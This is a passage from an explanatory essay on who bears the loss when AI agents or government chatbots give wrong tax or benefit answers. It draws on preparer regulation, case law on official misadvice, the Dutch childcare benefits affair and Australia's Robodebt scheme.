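Governments regulate people who file for others more closely than companies that sell software. In the United States, a paid tax preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position can owe $1,000 or half the fee for the return, whichever is more. For wilful or reckless conduct, this rises to $5,000 or 75% of the fee. The money goes to the government, so the client still has to sue for any loss. Under federal regulations, someone who provides only mechanical help, such as typing, is not a preparer. An agent that decides which tax credits a family can claim provides more than mechanical help, but it is less clear that its provider has the same duties as a human preparer.

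Australia requires anyone who charges for tax agent services to register with the Tax Practitioners Board. Registered agents must follow a code of conduct and carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients who have a valid claim against the agent. A taxpayer who gave a registered agent all the relevant information is also generally not liable to a penalty for the agent's careless mistake. A taxpayer who uses an unregistered AI agent does not get this protection.

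Britain began phasing in compulsory registration for tax advisers on 18 May 2026 and will finish by 31 March 2027, according to *Tax advisers* (2026) from HMRC, the tax authority. A business must register if it is paid to deal with HMRC for someone else, which includes filing a return, according to *MTAR10100* in HMRC's internal manual. An unregistered business may be unable to deal with HMRC and may face a financial penalty, as Deloitte's *Mandatory Registration of Tax Advisers* (2026) explains.

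HMRC's *MTAR10300* exempts businesses from registering if they only supply tax or accounting software for clients to use. That exemption suits a program in which the taxpayer enters the figures and presses "submit", but it fits poorly when a company charges for an agent that runs on the company's own servers, works out the figures and files the return unaided. The company could say it merely supplied software, but a human bookkeeper who did the same work for pay would have to register. HMRC's guidance doesn't mention AI agents, and it would be sensible to settle this before many companies offer them.

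Registration would not make a provider liable for every mistake. HMRC's new penalties for advisers' misconduct, in force since April 2026, apply to anyone who acts "with the intention of bringing about a loss of tax revenue", according to Tax Journal's *Concerns over the scope of new conduct rules for advisers*. They wouldn't apply to a company whose agent misreads payslips by accident, though some in the profession think the test is too broad. All these rules concern tax, so they don't cover the parent's benefit claim.

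### Dividing the loss

In the £3,850 example, suppose the parent paid the £50 penalty and a £400 nursery cancellation fee, and a court accepts the whole £450 as a foreseeable loss. The court then has to decide how much of that each party should bear.

The provider should probably bear most of the liability if it sold the agent for benefit claims. Gabison and Xian refer to an idea from the economics of law, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. That will rarely be the user. The provider knew that the form asked for monthly pay and that many people are paid fortnightly or every four weeks, and one automatic check of the pay period would have protected all its users.

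The developer of the language model is less directly involved in the mistake than the provider. It supplies the same model for thousands of other tasks and may never have seen a benefit form. It should bear a larger share of the cost if it advertised the model as reliable at reading payslips or hid a fault it knew about. Otherwise, the parent's claim is better directed at the provider, which chose the model and could test it. The two companies can divide the cost in their own contract, and the parent shouldn't have to work out which of them made the error.

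As with penalties, the parent's share should depend on what they could reasonably have noticed. If the agent displayed the £600 beside the approval button, a court might reduce the award by a quarter, so the provider would pay £337.50 and the parent would bear £112.50. If the agent hid the figure, the parent's share should be close to nothing.

The company is less responsible if the parent used a general-purpose assistant that it had never offered for benefit claims, because it had less reason to test the assistant on payslips and the parent took a bigger risk. But a company that lets its assistant submit official forms can foresee that people will use it to claim benefits, so it should still bear some responsibility even if it advertised the assistant only for holidays and shopping.

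Courts will need evidence of how the agent worked before they can divide fault in this way. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the system's goals, how it predicted the effects of its actions, and what safeguards it had, then trace these back to the people and companies responsible. In the parent's case, the missing pay-period check would be evidence against whoever designed the form-filling software. This inquiry might be worthwhile in a case about thousands of claims, but expert evidence would cost far more than £450.

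### Strict liability, insurance and free help

One way to avoid that cost is *strict liability*, under which the provider pays for a loss its agent causes even if the provider was careful. The citizen would need to prove only the error and the loss. This would give providers a reason to prevent mistakes that no court would call negligent, and would spread the cost of losses among all their customers. Legislators could also require insurance, so that users would still be compensated if a small company went bankrupt.

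The cost might be modest in an ordinary year. Suppose a provider files 100,000 claims, one in 200 contains an error that costs the citizen money, and the average loss is £600. The provider would pay £300,000 (500 × £600), or £3 a claim. A company that charges £30 a claim could cover this, but a charity that charges nothing would have to raise another £300,000 from donors or help fewer people.

Insurance would cost more than £3 a claim because a single fault can affect thousands of users at once. If a faulty update caused 4,000 parents to miss £3,850 each, the bill would be £15.4 million. An insurer would have to set aside money for that possibility and charge for it, if it offered cover at all. Gabison and Xian note that providers may refuse risks they cannot quantify. They suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified their rights.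 This could work between a provider and a developer, but someone claiming a benefit cannot negotiate a technology company's standard terms.

The objection that strict liability would end free help is serious. Charities and volunteers help many people who cannot afford an adviser, and the law often treats them more leniently. For example, HMRC does not require a charity to register for giving free tax advice. A charity that could lose its whole budget through one software error would probably stop offering the agent. Its clients would go back to struggling with the forms themselves, and some would miss benefits because they never claimed.

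But an exemption for every agent that is free to use would be too wide. Large technology companies also give assistants away, to attract paying customers or collect data, and they can afford insurance. The European product directive takes a better approach by covering free software that companies supply commercially. An exemption for charities would also leave poor claimants with the weakest rights to compensation, although a lost payment hurts them most.

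A reasonable compromise would make commercial providers strictly liable for the filings their agents submit, up to a fixed sum per filing. This would cover penalties and lost benefits caused by a misread document or a misapplied rule, but not by false information from the citizen. Charities would be liable only for carelessness, and a shared insurance fund would compensate their clients for other errors. A levy on commercial providers could pay for the fund, so that people who got free help from a charity would still be protected. Commercial prices would rise a little, and the fund would need a limit on payouts for disasters like the £15.4 million one.

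## When the government supplies the agent

When a public body supplies the agent, the same body helps the parent complete the form, decides how much to award, and may later decide whether the parent was to blame for any errors in the form. A company or charity that supplies an agent has no say in what the benefit office does after the agent gets a claim wrong.

### Helping with a claim and judging it

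The two jobs are usually compatible, since an honest claimant and a well-run benefit office both want a correct claim. They can conflict when the rules offer a choice. A British parent on Universal Credit can get back up to 85% of their childcare costs through that benefit. Tax-Free Childcare, which the tax authority runs, adds £2 for every £8 a parent pays, and a family cannot receive both. On a nursery bill of £500 a month, Universal Credit could cover £425 and Tax-Free Childcare £100. An agent could correctly find that the parent qualified for Tax-Free Childcare, apply for it, and leave the family £325 a month worse off, plus any other Universal Credit they lost. A later check would find no mistake, because every statement in the filing would be true.

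This could happen even if nobody designed the agent to save money. Auditors and ministers notice overpayments, but hardly anyone notices unclaimed benefits, so a department that tests its agent mainly for overpayments will probably end up with one that asks for more proof and suggests fewer claims.

A government body that doesn't pay benefits has less reason to protect the benefits budget. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK Chat, is one such body and is part of the science department. But it can't make commitments on behalf of the offices that pay benefits.

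People may tell a friendly agent things they would hesitate to tell a benefit office, such as how many nights a week a partner stays. An independent adviser would normally keep that confidential. But the October 2025 privacy notice for the Government Digital Service's chatbot, *GOV.UK Chat*, allows the service to share users' data to prevent fraud or when the law requires it.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs shows that a public body can both help people with their claims and decide those claims, under rules that favour the claimant. By law it must help veterans gather evidence for disability claims and give them the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is evenly balanced. If it fails to help, a reviewer can send the claim back. Legislators could give government AI agents a similar duty to mention every benefit a citizen appears to qualify for, and to compare the options when the citizen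 can have only one. The public body should also publish how often its agent's errors cost citizens money and how often they cost the state money. If nearly all the errors went against citizens, outsiders could see that the agent favoured the state.

### Wrong advice in American law

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a federal disability pension and drove a school bus. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job. Until 1982 this applied only to people who reached the limit two years in a row, but Congress then reduced it to one year. When Richmond had the chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The office told him the old rule and later gave him an official form that repeated it. He took the overtime and went over the limit. The Office of Personnel Management, which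 ran the pension, stopped it for six months, and he lost $3,993.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against Richmond by seven votes to two. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if a law appropriates it. Congress had not authorised a pension for someone who earned too much, and the majority held that an official's mistake could not authorise one either. The majority also feared that the government would give people less information if it had to pay for wrong answers. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but rejected the constitutional argument, arguing that Congress had already appropriated money for these pensions and the dispute was only about who qualified.

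The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in other ways. Its reasoning concerns payments that a statute doesn't allow, so officials can still cancel a penalty or waive a debt if Congress has given them that power.

Bad advice can also stop people from claiming at all. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official wrongly told Ann Hansen that she didn't qualify for a benefit, so she didn't apply. She learned of the mistake about a year later, and the Supreme Court refused to treat her as having applied on the day she asked. Congress has since changed the law so that if misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration stops someone from applying for Social Security benefits, the Administration can treat them as having applied on the day it misinformed them. The same rule would help a parent whom an agent wrongly told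 not to claim, but a chatbot is neither an officer nor an employee. Congress should extend the rule to chatbots before the Administration relies heavily on them.

### Legitimate expectation and protected trust

British courts ask whether it would be unfair for a public body to break a promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and other severely disabled patients that Mardon House would be their home for life, then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise, which had given Coughlan what lawyers call a *legitimate expectation*.

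The conditions are strict. The promise must be clear and without relevant qualification, and it should come from the deciding body or someone authorised to speak for it. Someone who asks the tax authority for a ruling must put "all his cards face up on the table". Courts also won't order a payment that an Act of Parliament forbids. A British claimant who receives a wrong answer about entitlement may therefore be no better off than Richmond.

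The doctrine helps more when officials have a choice. In *K* (2023), a Universal Credit claimant questioned her payments, and the Department for Work and Pensions assured her that they were correct. It later demanded more than £8,000 back. The High Court found the department's refusal to waive the debt unlawful, partly because of those assurances. The department had the power to let her keep the money, so the court could protect her expectation without contradicting the statute.

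German law protects recipients more strongly, through the doctrine of *Vertrauensschutz*, or protected trust, in its Social Code. Before a benefit office withdraws an award that was unlawful from the start, it must weigh the claimant's trust in the award against the public interest. Trust normally deserves protection once the claimant has spent the money. Claimants lose that protection if they committed fraud, gave false information intentionally or through gross negligence, or knew the award was wrong, or were grossly negligent in not knowing. Under this rule, a parent who was merely careless about the £600 could probably keep the £3,850, and the office could correct only future payments.

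German benefit bodies must also advise people about their rights. If someone loses money because the advice was wrong, the social courts can order the body to put them in the position they would have been in with correct advice, without proof that any official was careless. The courts can order only what the body can lawfully do. For example, the body can treat a late application as if it had arrived on time, but it couldn't treat someone in Richmond's position as having earned less.

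### Automated legal guidance

Two American law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, have studied what they call automated legal guidance, meaning the chatbots and question-and-answer tools that public bodies use to explain the law, such as the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant. They found that these tools often present complicated law as if it were simple, which they call "simplexity". Someone who follows a simplified answer that is too generous may owe more tax and a penalty, while someone who follows one that is too strict may overpay and never know. Blank and Osofsky also object that people can often defend themselves against a penalty by citing advice they paid for, but usually can't do so by citing the government's free tool.

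They then surveyed tools across the federal government and interviewed officials for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent body that advises public bodies on procedure. In 2022 the Conference made non-binding recommendations that public bodies explain their tools' limits, link to the underlying law, and let users obtain a dated record of the exchange where practicable. It also asked them to consider whether to protect users from penalties if they relied on a tool in good faith, and to announce the decision prominently.

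Most of the tools studied gave scripted answers. An official could often work out later what a user had seen, because the same choices led to the same text. A language model can word its answer differently each time, which makes the dated record much more important.

### MyCity

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. Journalists at The Markup, a news site, tested it in March 2024. The chatbot said that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. Ten of the site's staff separately asked whether landlords had to accept the vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer. When asked, the chatbot also said that it was suitable for professional business advice.

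The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would shut it down to save money.

The city could have forgiven its own fines for anyone who followed the chatbot's advice. But a government that takes responsibility for its agent's mistakes still can't give away other people's rights, such as the workers' right to their tips or the tenants' right to use their vouchers.

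### How accurate GOV.UK Chat is

GOV.UK Chat scored 90% for accuracy. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), assessors passed an answer only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many that failed answered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions in the first weeks after its quiet release in March 2026 and performed as well as in the pilot. If all those questions were in scope, it gave about 13,200 answers (15,000 × 0.88), of which roughly 1,320 fell short.

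A partial answer can be as harmful as a false one. For *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that helps people who can't afford tax advice, asked the chatbot whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment. It began with a firm no, but the charge depends on total taxable income, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from savings or rent would be over the £35,000 threshold. The answer went on to suggest checking this, but some readers would have stopped at "no". The chatbot also said that giving a house to a sister would not trigger capital gains tax, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. It did well on a question about bank interest. LITRG found it less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90%, though LITRG's sample was much smaller.

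The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some people who tested the chatbot thought its answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, while others expected to spot any mistake themselves. The designers responded by explaining hallucination to new users. The app now has three introductory screens, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and asks users to check the sources, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

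### Who bears the risk of a wrong answer

Legally, the British government leaves almost all the risk with the user. The app's terms (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK app*) also cover the chatbot. They offer the app "as is" and exclude liability for lost benefits, even when negligence caused the loss. Under these terms, users should get professional advice before acting on anything in the app. The chatbot's own terms (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2025) make users responsible for checking its answers.

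A court might refuse to enforce an unfair exclusion, since British consumer law can apply to government departments. But these warnings would also weaken a claim of legitimate expectation, because an answer qualified in this way is not a clear promise.

The government maintains that the chatbot doesn't give advice. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's transparency record, describes a second language model that filters advice out of the replies. Yet telling a pensioner that they needn't return a payment is advice in any ordinary sense. The record also lists no appeal route, because the tool makes no decisions. The lack of an appeal route will be harder to defend once a government agent completes and submits the form.

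America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources", as quoted in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). The executive order behind it also promises accurate and reliable AI, according to Bureaucracy Times, but such orders normally include a clause saying they create no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Official sources, such as Richmond's form, can also be wrong. In *AI no substitute for robust and inclusive public services*, Lynch warned that New Zealand's GovGPT would repeat any outdated or conflicting information on government websites.

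Montana's insurance and securities regulator, Montana CSI, calls its assistant an "AI Agent". Montana CSI's *Terms of Service* require users to verify all of the assistant's output and do not guarantee its accuracy.

### Binding answers and protection from penalties

The strongest remedy would be to make the agent's answers binding. For benefits, legislators would have to authorise this, because of *Richmond* and the British rule against payments that a statute forbids. If one answer in ten is deficient, few governments would agree to it, and those that did might restrict the agent to very safe questions. A public body could instead bind itself to a limited set of clearly labelled answers that officials have checked, such as whether a form requires monthly or fortnightly pay.

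Protection from penalties would cost much less and is easier to justify, because it seems wrong for the state to punish someone for following its own instructions. American law already requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its staff's wrong written advice, if the taxpayer asked in writing, gave accurate information and reasonably relied on the reply. Similarly, under HMRC's internal manual, a taxpayer who gave HMRC all the details and followed its wrong advice has not been careless. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries* points out that the chatbot doesn't draw on HMRC's manuals, so its answers probably couldn't cover this.

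Users of GOV.UK Chat would struggle to meet HMRC's condition. LITRG advises them to give as much information as possible, but the terms forbid entering personal data. The law should protect people who answered the agent's questions honestly and acted on its reply. If the agent never asked about other income, the pensioner shouldn't face a penalty for not mentioning it.

### Transcripts and compensation

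None of this helps people who can't prove what the agent told them. LITRG and Ross Martin both suggest taking screenshots, but most people won't think of that until there is a dispute. Under its October 2025 privacy notice, the Government Digital Service keeps conversations for 12 months, and users can request a copy of their data. Twelve months is too short for tax. If someone asks a question in June 2026 and files the return on 31 January 2027, HMRC can open an ordinary enquiry until 31 January 2028, but the service will delete the conversation in June 2027.

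In the United States, America.gov's privacy page promises not to save conversations, Bureaucracy Times reports. This protects people who ask sensitive questions, but it leaves them without evidence of what the chatbot told them. Asking again may not help, because the answer can change. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reported that some of the chatbot's answers changed within hours of the launch. Montana, by contrast, records conversations with its assistant, and they may count as public records.

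A digital signature could reduce this conflict between privacy and proof. The public body could give each user a signed, dated copy of the conversation, including the guidance the agent relied on, and then delete its own copy. The user could still prove years later that the copy was genuine, and there would be no central store of people's worries about their benefits for anyone to search. If the agent also submitted a form, the public body should keep its copy for as long as it can demand repayment or impose a penalty.

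For people who missed a benefit altogether, the best chance of getting money may be compensation for maladministration, or poor administration. The Department for Work and Pensions can make a special payment to someone who lost a benefit through its mistake, even when the rules prevent it from backdating the benefit itself. Australia has a similar scheme for loss caused by defective administration, which can include wrong advice. Payment under both schemes is discretionary. The British ombudsman can investigate a refusal but can't force the government to pay. In 2024 the ombudsman recommended compensation for women whom the department had been slow to tell about a rise in their pension age, and ministers refused to pay it.

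A parent who missed out on £3,850 because of a government agent would face two more obstacles. Officials could argue that an occasional wrong answer was not maladministration, because they had warned users to expect some. And if one department ran the agent while another paid the benefit, each could refer the parent to the other. The government should name one office to take these complaints and pay compensation, then divide the cost between the departments.

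## The Dutch childcare benefits affair and errors by intermediaries

Many parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair (*toeslagenaffaire*) had claimed benefit for a childminder they found through an agency, a private business that drew up the contract and handled the payments. When tax officials suspected an agency of fraud or found gaps in its records, they often stopped the parents' benefit and demanded that the parents repay what they had already received. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

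### Parents, childminders and agencies

The benefit dates from 2005 and pays most to working parents on low incomes. The benefits office, a department of the tax authority, pays it in advance and settles the final amount the following year. A parent who uses a childminder pays the agency, which keeps a fee and passes the rest on to the childminder. The parent must be able to prove how many hours of care the child received, what the agency charged and that they paid the whole bill. Much of this evidence comes from the agency and the childminder, so a parent can be left without proof because somebody else kept poor records.

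An agency called De Appelbloesem offered "free" childcare, in which parents paid little or nothing of the contribution the law required. Some parents had believed what the agency told them. In a motion tabled in November 2010, the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked the government to recover the money from fraudulent agencies and leave parents alone if they had acted in good faith. Two ministers replied in January 2011 that people might well hand over an application in good faith, but that they remained responsible for its accuracy and could sue the agency. De Appelbloesem had by then been bankrupt for six months, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister who co-signed the reply, testified that he hadn't known about the bankruptcy.

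### The CAF 11 case

In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect Dutch benefits, the tax authority set up a team called CAF to pursue people who organised large-scale fraud. One of its cases, CAF 11, concerned a childminder agency. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) reconstructed the case for the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies.

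After reports of possible misuse, inspectors made unannounced visits to 20 childminders in November 2013 and found that timesheets were often missing or didn't match the agency's copies. They advised the benefits office to invite every parent in to show their own documents. The inspectors examined the agency's books in May 2014 and had more questions, but they didn't determine in either inquiry whether individual parents were entitled to their money.

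On 9 July 2014 the office nevertheless decided to end the benefit of all 232 parents who used the agency, from 1 September. By law, officials should first have asked for documents, then sent a reminder, then suspended payment if they had a concrete reason for suspicion, and ended the benefit only once they had found that the parent wasn't entitled to it. The office skipped these steps and explained that parents might have fabricated evidence if it had asked for documents first. It also said that about €2.4 million a year was at stake and that stopping early would keep any later debt smaller. Those are better reasons, but suspending payment would have achieved the same.

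The first letter, dated 15 July, told parents that they would receive no more childcare benefit that year, but not that they could object. A second letter asked for proof six days later, when many families were abroad on holiday. Others took everything on the list to the tax office. One clerk noted that a couple's papers looked correct and asked a colleague to phone if anything was missing. The office still gave no parent a second chance to supply documents, and its decisions did not specify which were missing. Its computer system rejected new applications starting on 1 September, and staff had instructions to promise callers nothing.

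In October and November the office demanded repayment of nearly all these parents' benefit for January to August, and in many cases for 2012 or 2013 as well. Part of its reasoning was circular. Parents had to pay the agency for the whole year to qualify, but most could not pay from September because the office had stopped their benefit. The office then treated these unpaid bills as a reason to reclaim the benefit for the earlier months.

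Parents filed 390 objections. The office missed the legal deadline in 160 cases, by 18 months on average. By November 2016 it had decided 344 objections and accepted just over half. Even parents who won were too late to get benefit from September 2014 onwards, and those who had kept their child with the childminder now owed the agency money.

In March 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled that the office had stopped the benefit unlawfully and that the parent in that case was entitled to benefit for the first eight months. In another case it accepted that the sudden stop had left the family unable to pay for the last four months of childcare, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. The official count of parents in CAF 11 later rose to 302 because it included 67 parents who had received benefit only in 2012 or 2013 (parliamentary questions, Tweede Kamer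 (2019)).

After consulting fiscal investigators and prosecutors, the CAF team concluded that the agency had not committed fraud. Senior tax officials had known that action against whole groups could hit innocent parents. They talked of 80% bad and 20% good, a ratio they had assumed without supporting figures. Even if the ratio had been right, about 46 of the 232 families would have done nothing wrong.

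### All-or-nothing recovery

Gaps in the paperwork were so expensive because the office took what the Dutch call the all-or-nothing approach. If parents couldn't prove they had paid the full cost of childcare, the office decided they were entitled to nothing for that year. It later did the same over administrative defects such as a missing signature.

Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent pays €1,000. The parent can prove all but €100 of their own share. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they must repay the full €10,000. Marseille, a legal expert who testified to the inquiry, suggested a milder method, which he illustrated with similar figures. The parent cannot account for 10% of their contribution, so the office reduces the benefit by 10% and recovers €1,000. A third method calculates the benefit from the costs the parent did pay. That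 gives €9,909 (€10,000 × 10,900 ÷ 11,000), so the parent must repay €91.

The legislation didn't clearly require the harshest of these. In 2009 the benefits office asked the state's lawyer what to do about parents who had paid no contribution. He recommended a lower award after an individual assessment, though he thought the strict reading could be argued. The office chose the strict reading without consulting ministers and left it to the courts to confirm.

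For years the Council of State upheld demands for full repayment. In June 2016 it held that the law left no room to consider whether full repayment was disproportionate. Its rulings also discouraged politicians from relenting. In December 2012 Weekers agreed to ask De Appelbloesem's parents for only their unpaid contribution. Two days later the Council upheld full recovery from a parent who couldn't prove payment, and by February Weekers had accepted his officials' advice to reclaim everything.

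The office's argument was that parents who only ever had to repay the excess could overstate their costs and lose nothing when an inspector caught them. But a fine for deliberate overstatement would deter that without ruining someone who had lost a receipt.

In April 2019 the court ruled for a parent who had proved paying €11,775.56 of an €11,891 bill. The office had cancelled the entire year's benefit over the remaining €115.44, less than 1% of the bill. On 23 October the court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach altogether. It now read the same legislation as allowing a partial award and required the office to weigh the consequences for the parent. That December the government introduced awards in proportion to the costs paid.

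Some parents had no realistic way to repay. Parents could normally ask for instalments they could afford, and after two years the office stopped actively collecting the rest. It refused this to anyone whose debt it labelled as the result of intent or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each on a debt of €10,000, or risk losing their car or home. The office applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, often because they reported late that childcare had ended. When the government checked a sample in 2020, it judged 94% of the labels unjustified by the standards of that time.

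### The risk model

The office also used software to decide whose claims to check. Its risk-classification model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and used several dozen indicators to select applications that looked doubtful. Officials checked these by hand and could ask for more evidence. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

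The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for using nationality in the model and elsewhere, and for keeping records of people's second nationality that it no longer needed. In April 2022 the authority imposed another fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines went to the treasury, so the money stayed within the state.

The model influenced which parents were checked, and the recovery rules determined how much they had to repay for a mistake. The CAF 11 inquiry started with reports of misuse and visits to childminders. The office had adopted all-or-nothing recovery in 2009, several years before it began screening applications with the model. Even an unbiased model would have sent parents with a missing receipt to officials who reclaimed everything. With proportionate recovery, a biased model would still have subjected foreign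 parents to more checks, which is a wrong in itself, but a €100 gap would not have left them €10,000 in debt.

### Two parliamentary inquiries

The first inquiry questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. A month later it published its report, whose title means "unprecedented injustice". The committee found that the benefits office, the legislature and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The office had processed families en masse and branded many of them deliberate fraudsters. It also had a financial reason to look for wrongdoing, since it received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn this back every year by paying out less in benefits.

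Several ministers had helped start the hard line on fraud. They received warnings about its effects but mostly assumed these concerned isolated incidents, and the committee did not find that they knew everything the office was doing. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a general hardship clause, although the Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet had wanted the office to work mechanically, without exceptions that would slow it down. The committee also criticised the courts for explaining away, until October 2019, the principles that should have protected people.

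A second inquiry examined three decades of policy on fraud in benefits and social security. In the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "blind to people and the law", the committee concluded that cabinet and parliament had failed, the executive had acted unlawfully and the courts had given people too little protection. It particularly criticised MPs for pressing for tougher action and approving bad laws. The law made people responsible for complicated information and treated their mistakes as fraud. The committee warned that the same failures could happen again because their causes remained. Its chair opened his presentation with the words of a mother whom the tax authority had told to repay €125,000 (Van Nispen (2024), in *Speech Michiel van Nispen*).

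Beroepseer's *Het verhaal van het CAF-team* (2023) defends the CAF investigators. It argues that they had no power to stop or reclaim anyone's benefit and that parents harmed before the team existed also receive compensation, and it concludes that the real cause was the benefits law. This supports the view that the recovery rules caused much of the harm, but those rules did not require the office to end 232 families' benefit before asking them for any documents.

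### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Parents qualify if the office treated them with bias, as in CAF 11, if the strict rules hit them disproportionately hard, or if it wrongly accused them of intent or gross negligence. Parents who lost more than €30,000 can claim further compensation. The state also cancels debts to public bodies, pays off many private debts, and gives the victims' children between €2,000 and €10,000 depending on their age.

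Almost six years later, officials have completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to the government's letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for a decision on their additional losses. They can use a government scheme, MijnHerstel, or a foundation, SGH. SGH handles about 300 claims a month and would need to handle at least 675 for every eligible parent to receive an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland (2026), in *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*). Parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on their claim, according to an MP's question to the government (Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*). A bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer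 deadlines and give parents abroad the same support as those in the Netherlands (Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had also compensated at least 20,000 parents it had wrongly recognised as victims, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported. At €30,000 or more each, the payments total at least €600 million. The ministry isn't asking for the money back, which is understandable given how the affair began. But senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

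Money cannot repair some of the harm. Some victims' children went into care, and the government had promised to review all their files. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm that one victim's children had suffered. MPs questioned the government about the ruling the following week (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

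### What carries over to AI agents

In 2011, ministers said that parents should repay the state and then sue the agency. A benefit office would probably give the parent in the £3,850 example the same answer. Suing was useless against a bankrupt agency, and it would be little more use against a provider whose terms cap compensation at $100.

The recovery rule matters even more. Suppose that parent should have received £500 a month but got £885 for ten months. Proportionate recovery produces the debt of £3,850, which is the amount overpaid, while the all-or-nothing approach would reclaim the full £8,850 for the same misread payslip.

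CAF 11 also points to a risk in recording which agent prepared each claim. The record would let a benefit office find everyone affected by a shared fault, but the office could just as easily use it to treat every user of an agent as a suspect, and a popular agent might have thousands of times as many users as a childminder agency. If an agent misread one fortnightly payslip, officials would have good reason to check all its users who are paid fortnightly, but not to stop anyone's payments before checking or to suspect users of dishonesty.

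The comparison has limits because the agencies were businesses run by people. Some deliberately sold arrangements that broke the rules, and the director in CAF 11 could dispute the inspectors' findings, though he didn't see their report until December 2016. An AI agent earns no commission, although its provider may, and it could leave a more complete record than a childminder's timesheets.

The childcare benefits affair is weak evidence that relying on an intermediary is dangerous in itself, because the main wrong was the state's own conduct. Even an AI agent that had kept every receipt and answered each letter on the day it arrived could not have supplied a missing document that officials refused to identify. The benefits office would still have stopped the payments on 1 September.

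## Robodebt and Michigan's automated fraud findings

Dutch parents usually lost their childcare benefit because a document was missing or somebody else had kept poor records. In Australia and Michigan, governments also demanded money from people whose records were complete and correct. Computers compared what people had told the benefit office with what their employers had reported to the government. A mismatch could lead to a debt, and in Michigan to a finding of fraud.

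### How averaging created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Working-age benefits depended on recipients' earnings in each fortnight, which they had to report themselves. The Australian Taxation Office usually had only an annual total from each employer. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefit offices, divided that total equally among the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with the recipient's reports.

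Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averaging spreads evenly at A$1,000 a fortnight. If a hypothetical benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the person appears to have been overpaid A$500 in every fortnight on benefit, or A$6,500 in total. They owe nothing, and both the tax record and their own reports are correct.

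The method gave the right answer for people who earned the same amount all year. But people on benefits often do casual or seasonal work, so it was least reliable for the people the department applied it to. The software could also count one job twice if the employer's name in the tax records differed from the name the recipient had given.

The department wrote to people about the mismatch and left them to explain it. If they didn't reply, or couldn't supply enough evidence, the department used the averaged figure to calculate a debt. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might need six-year-old payslips from an employer that had since closed. The person in the example would have to prove that they had not worked for half a year. Officials had the power to get pay records from employers and had often used it before, but the new scheme saved money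 by leaving that work to recipients. The government collected the debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On average, it claimed roughly A$4,070 per person and collected roughly A$1,970 from each person who paid.

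### Warnings that officials ignored

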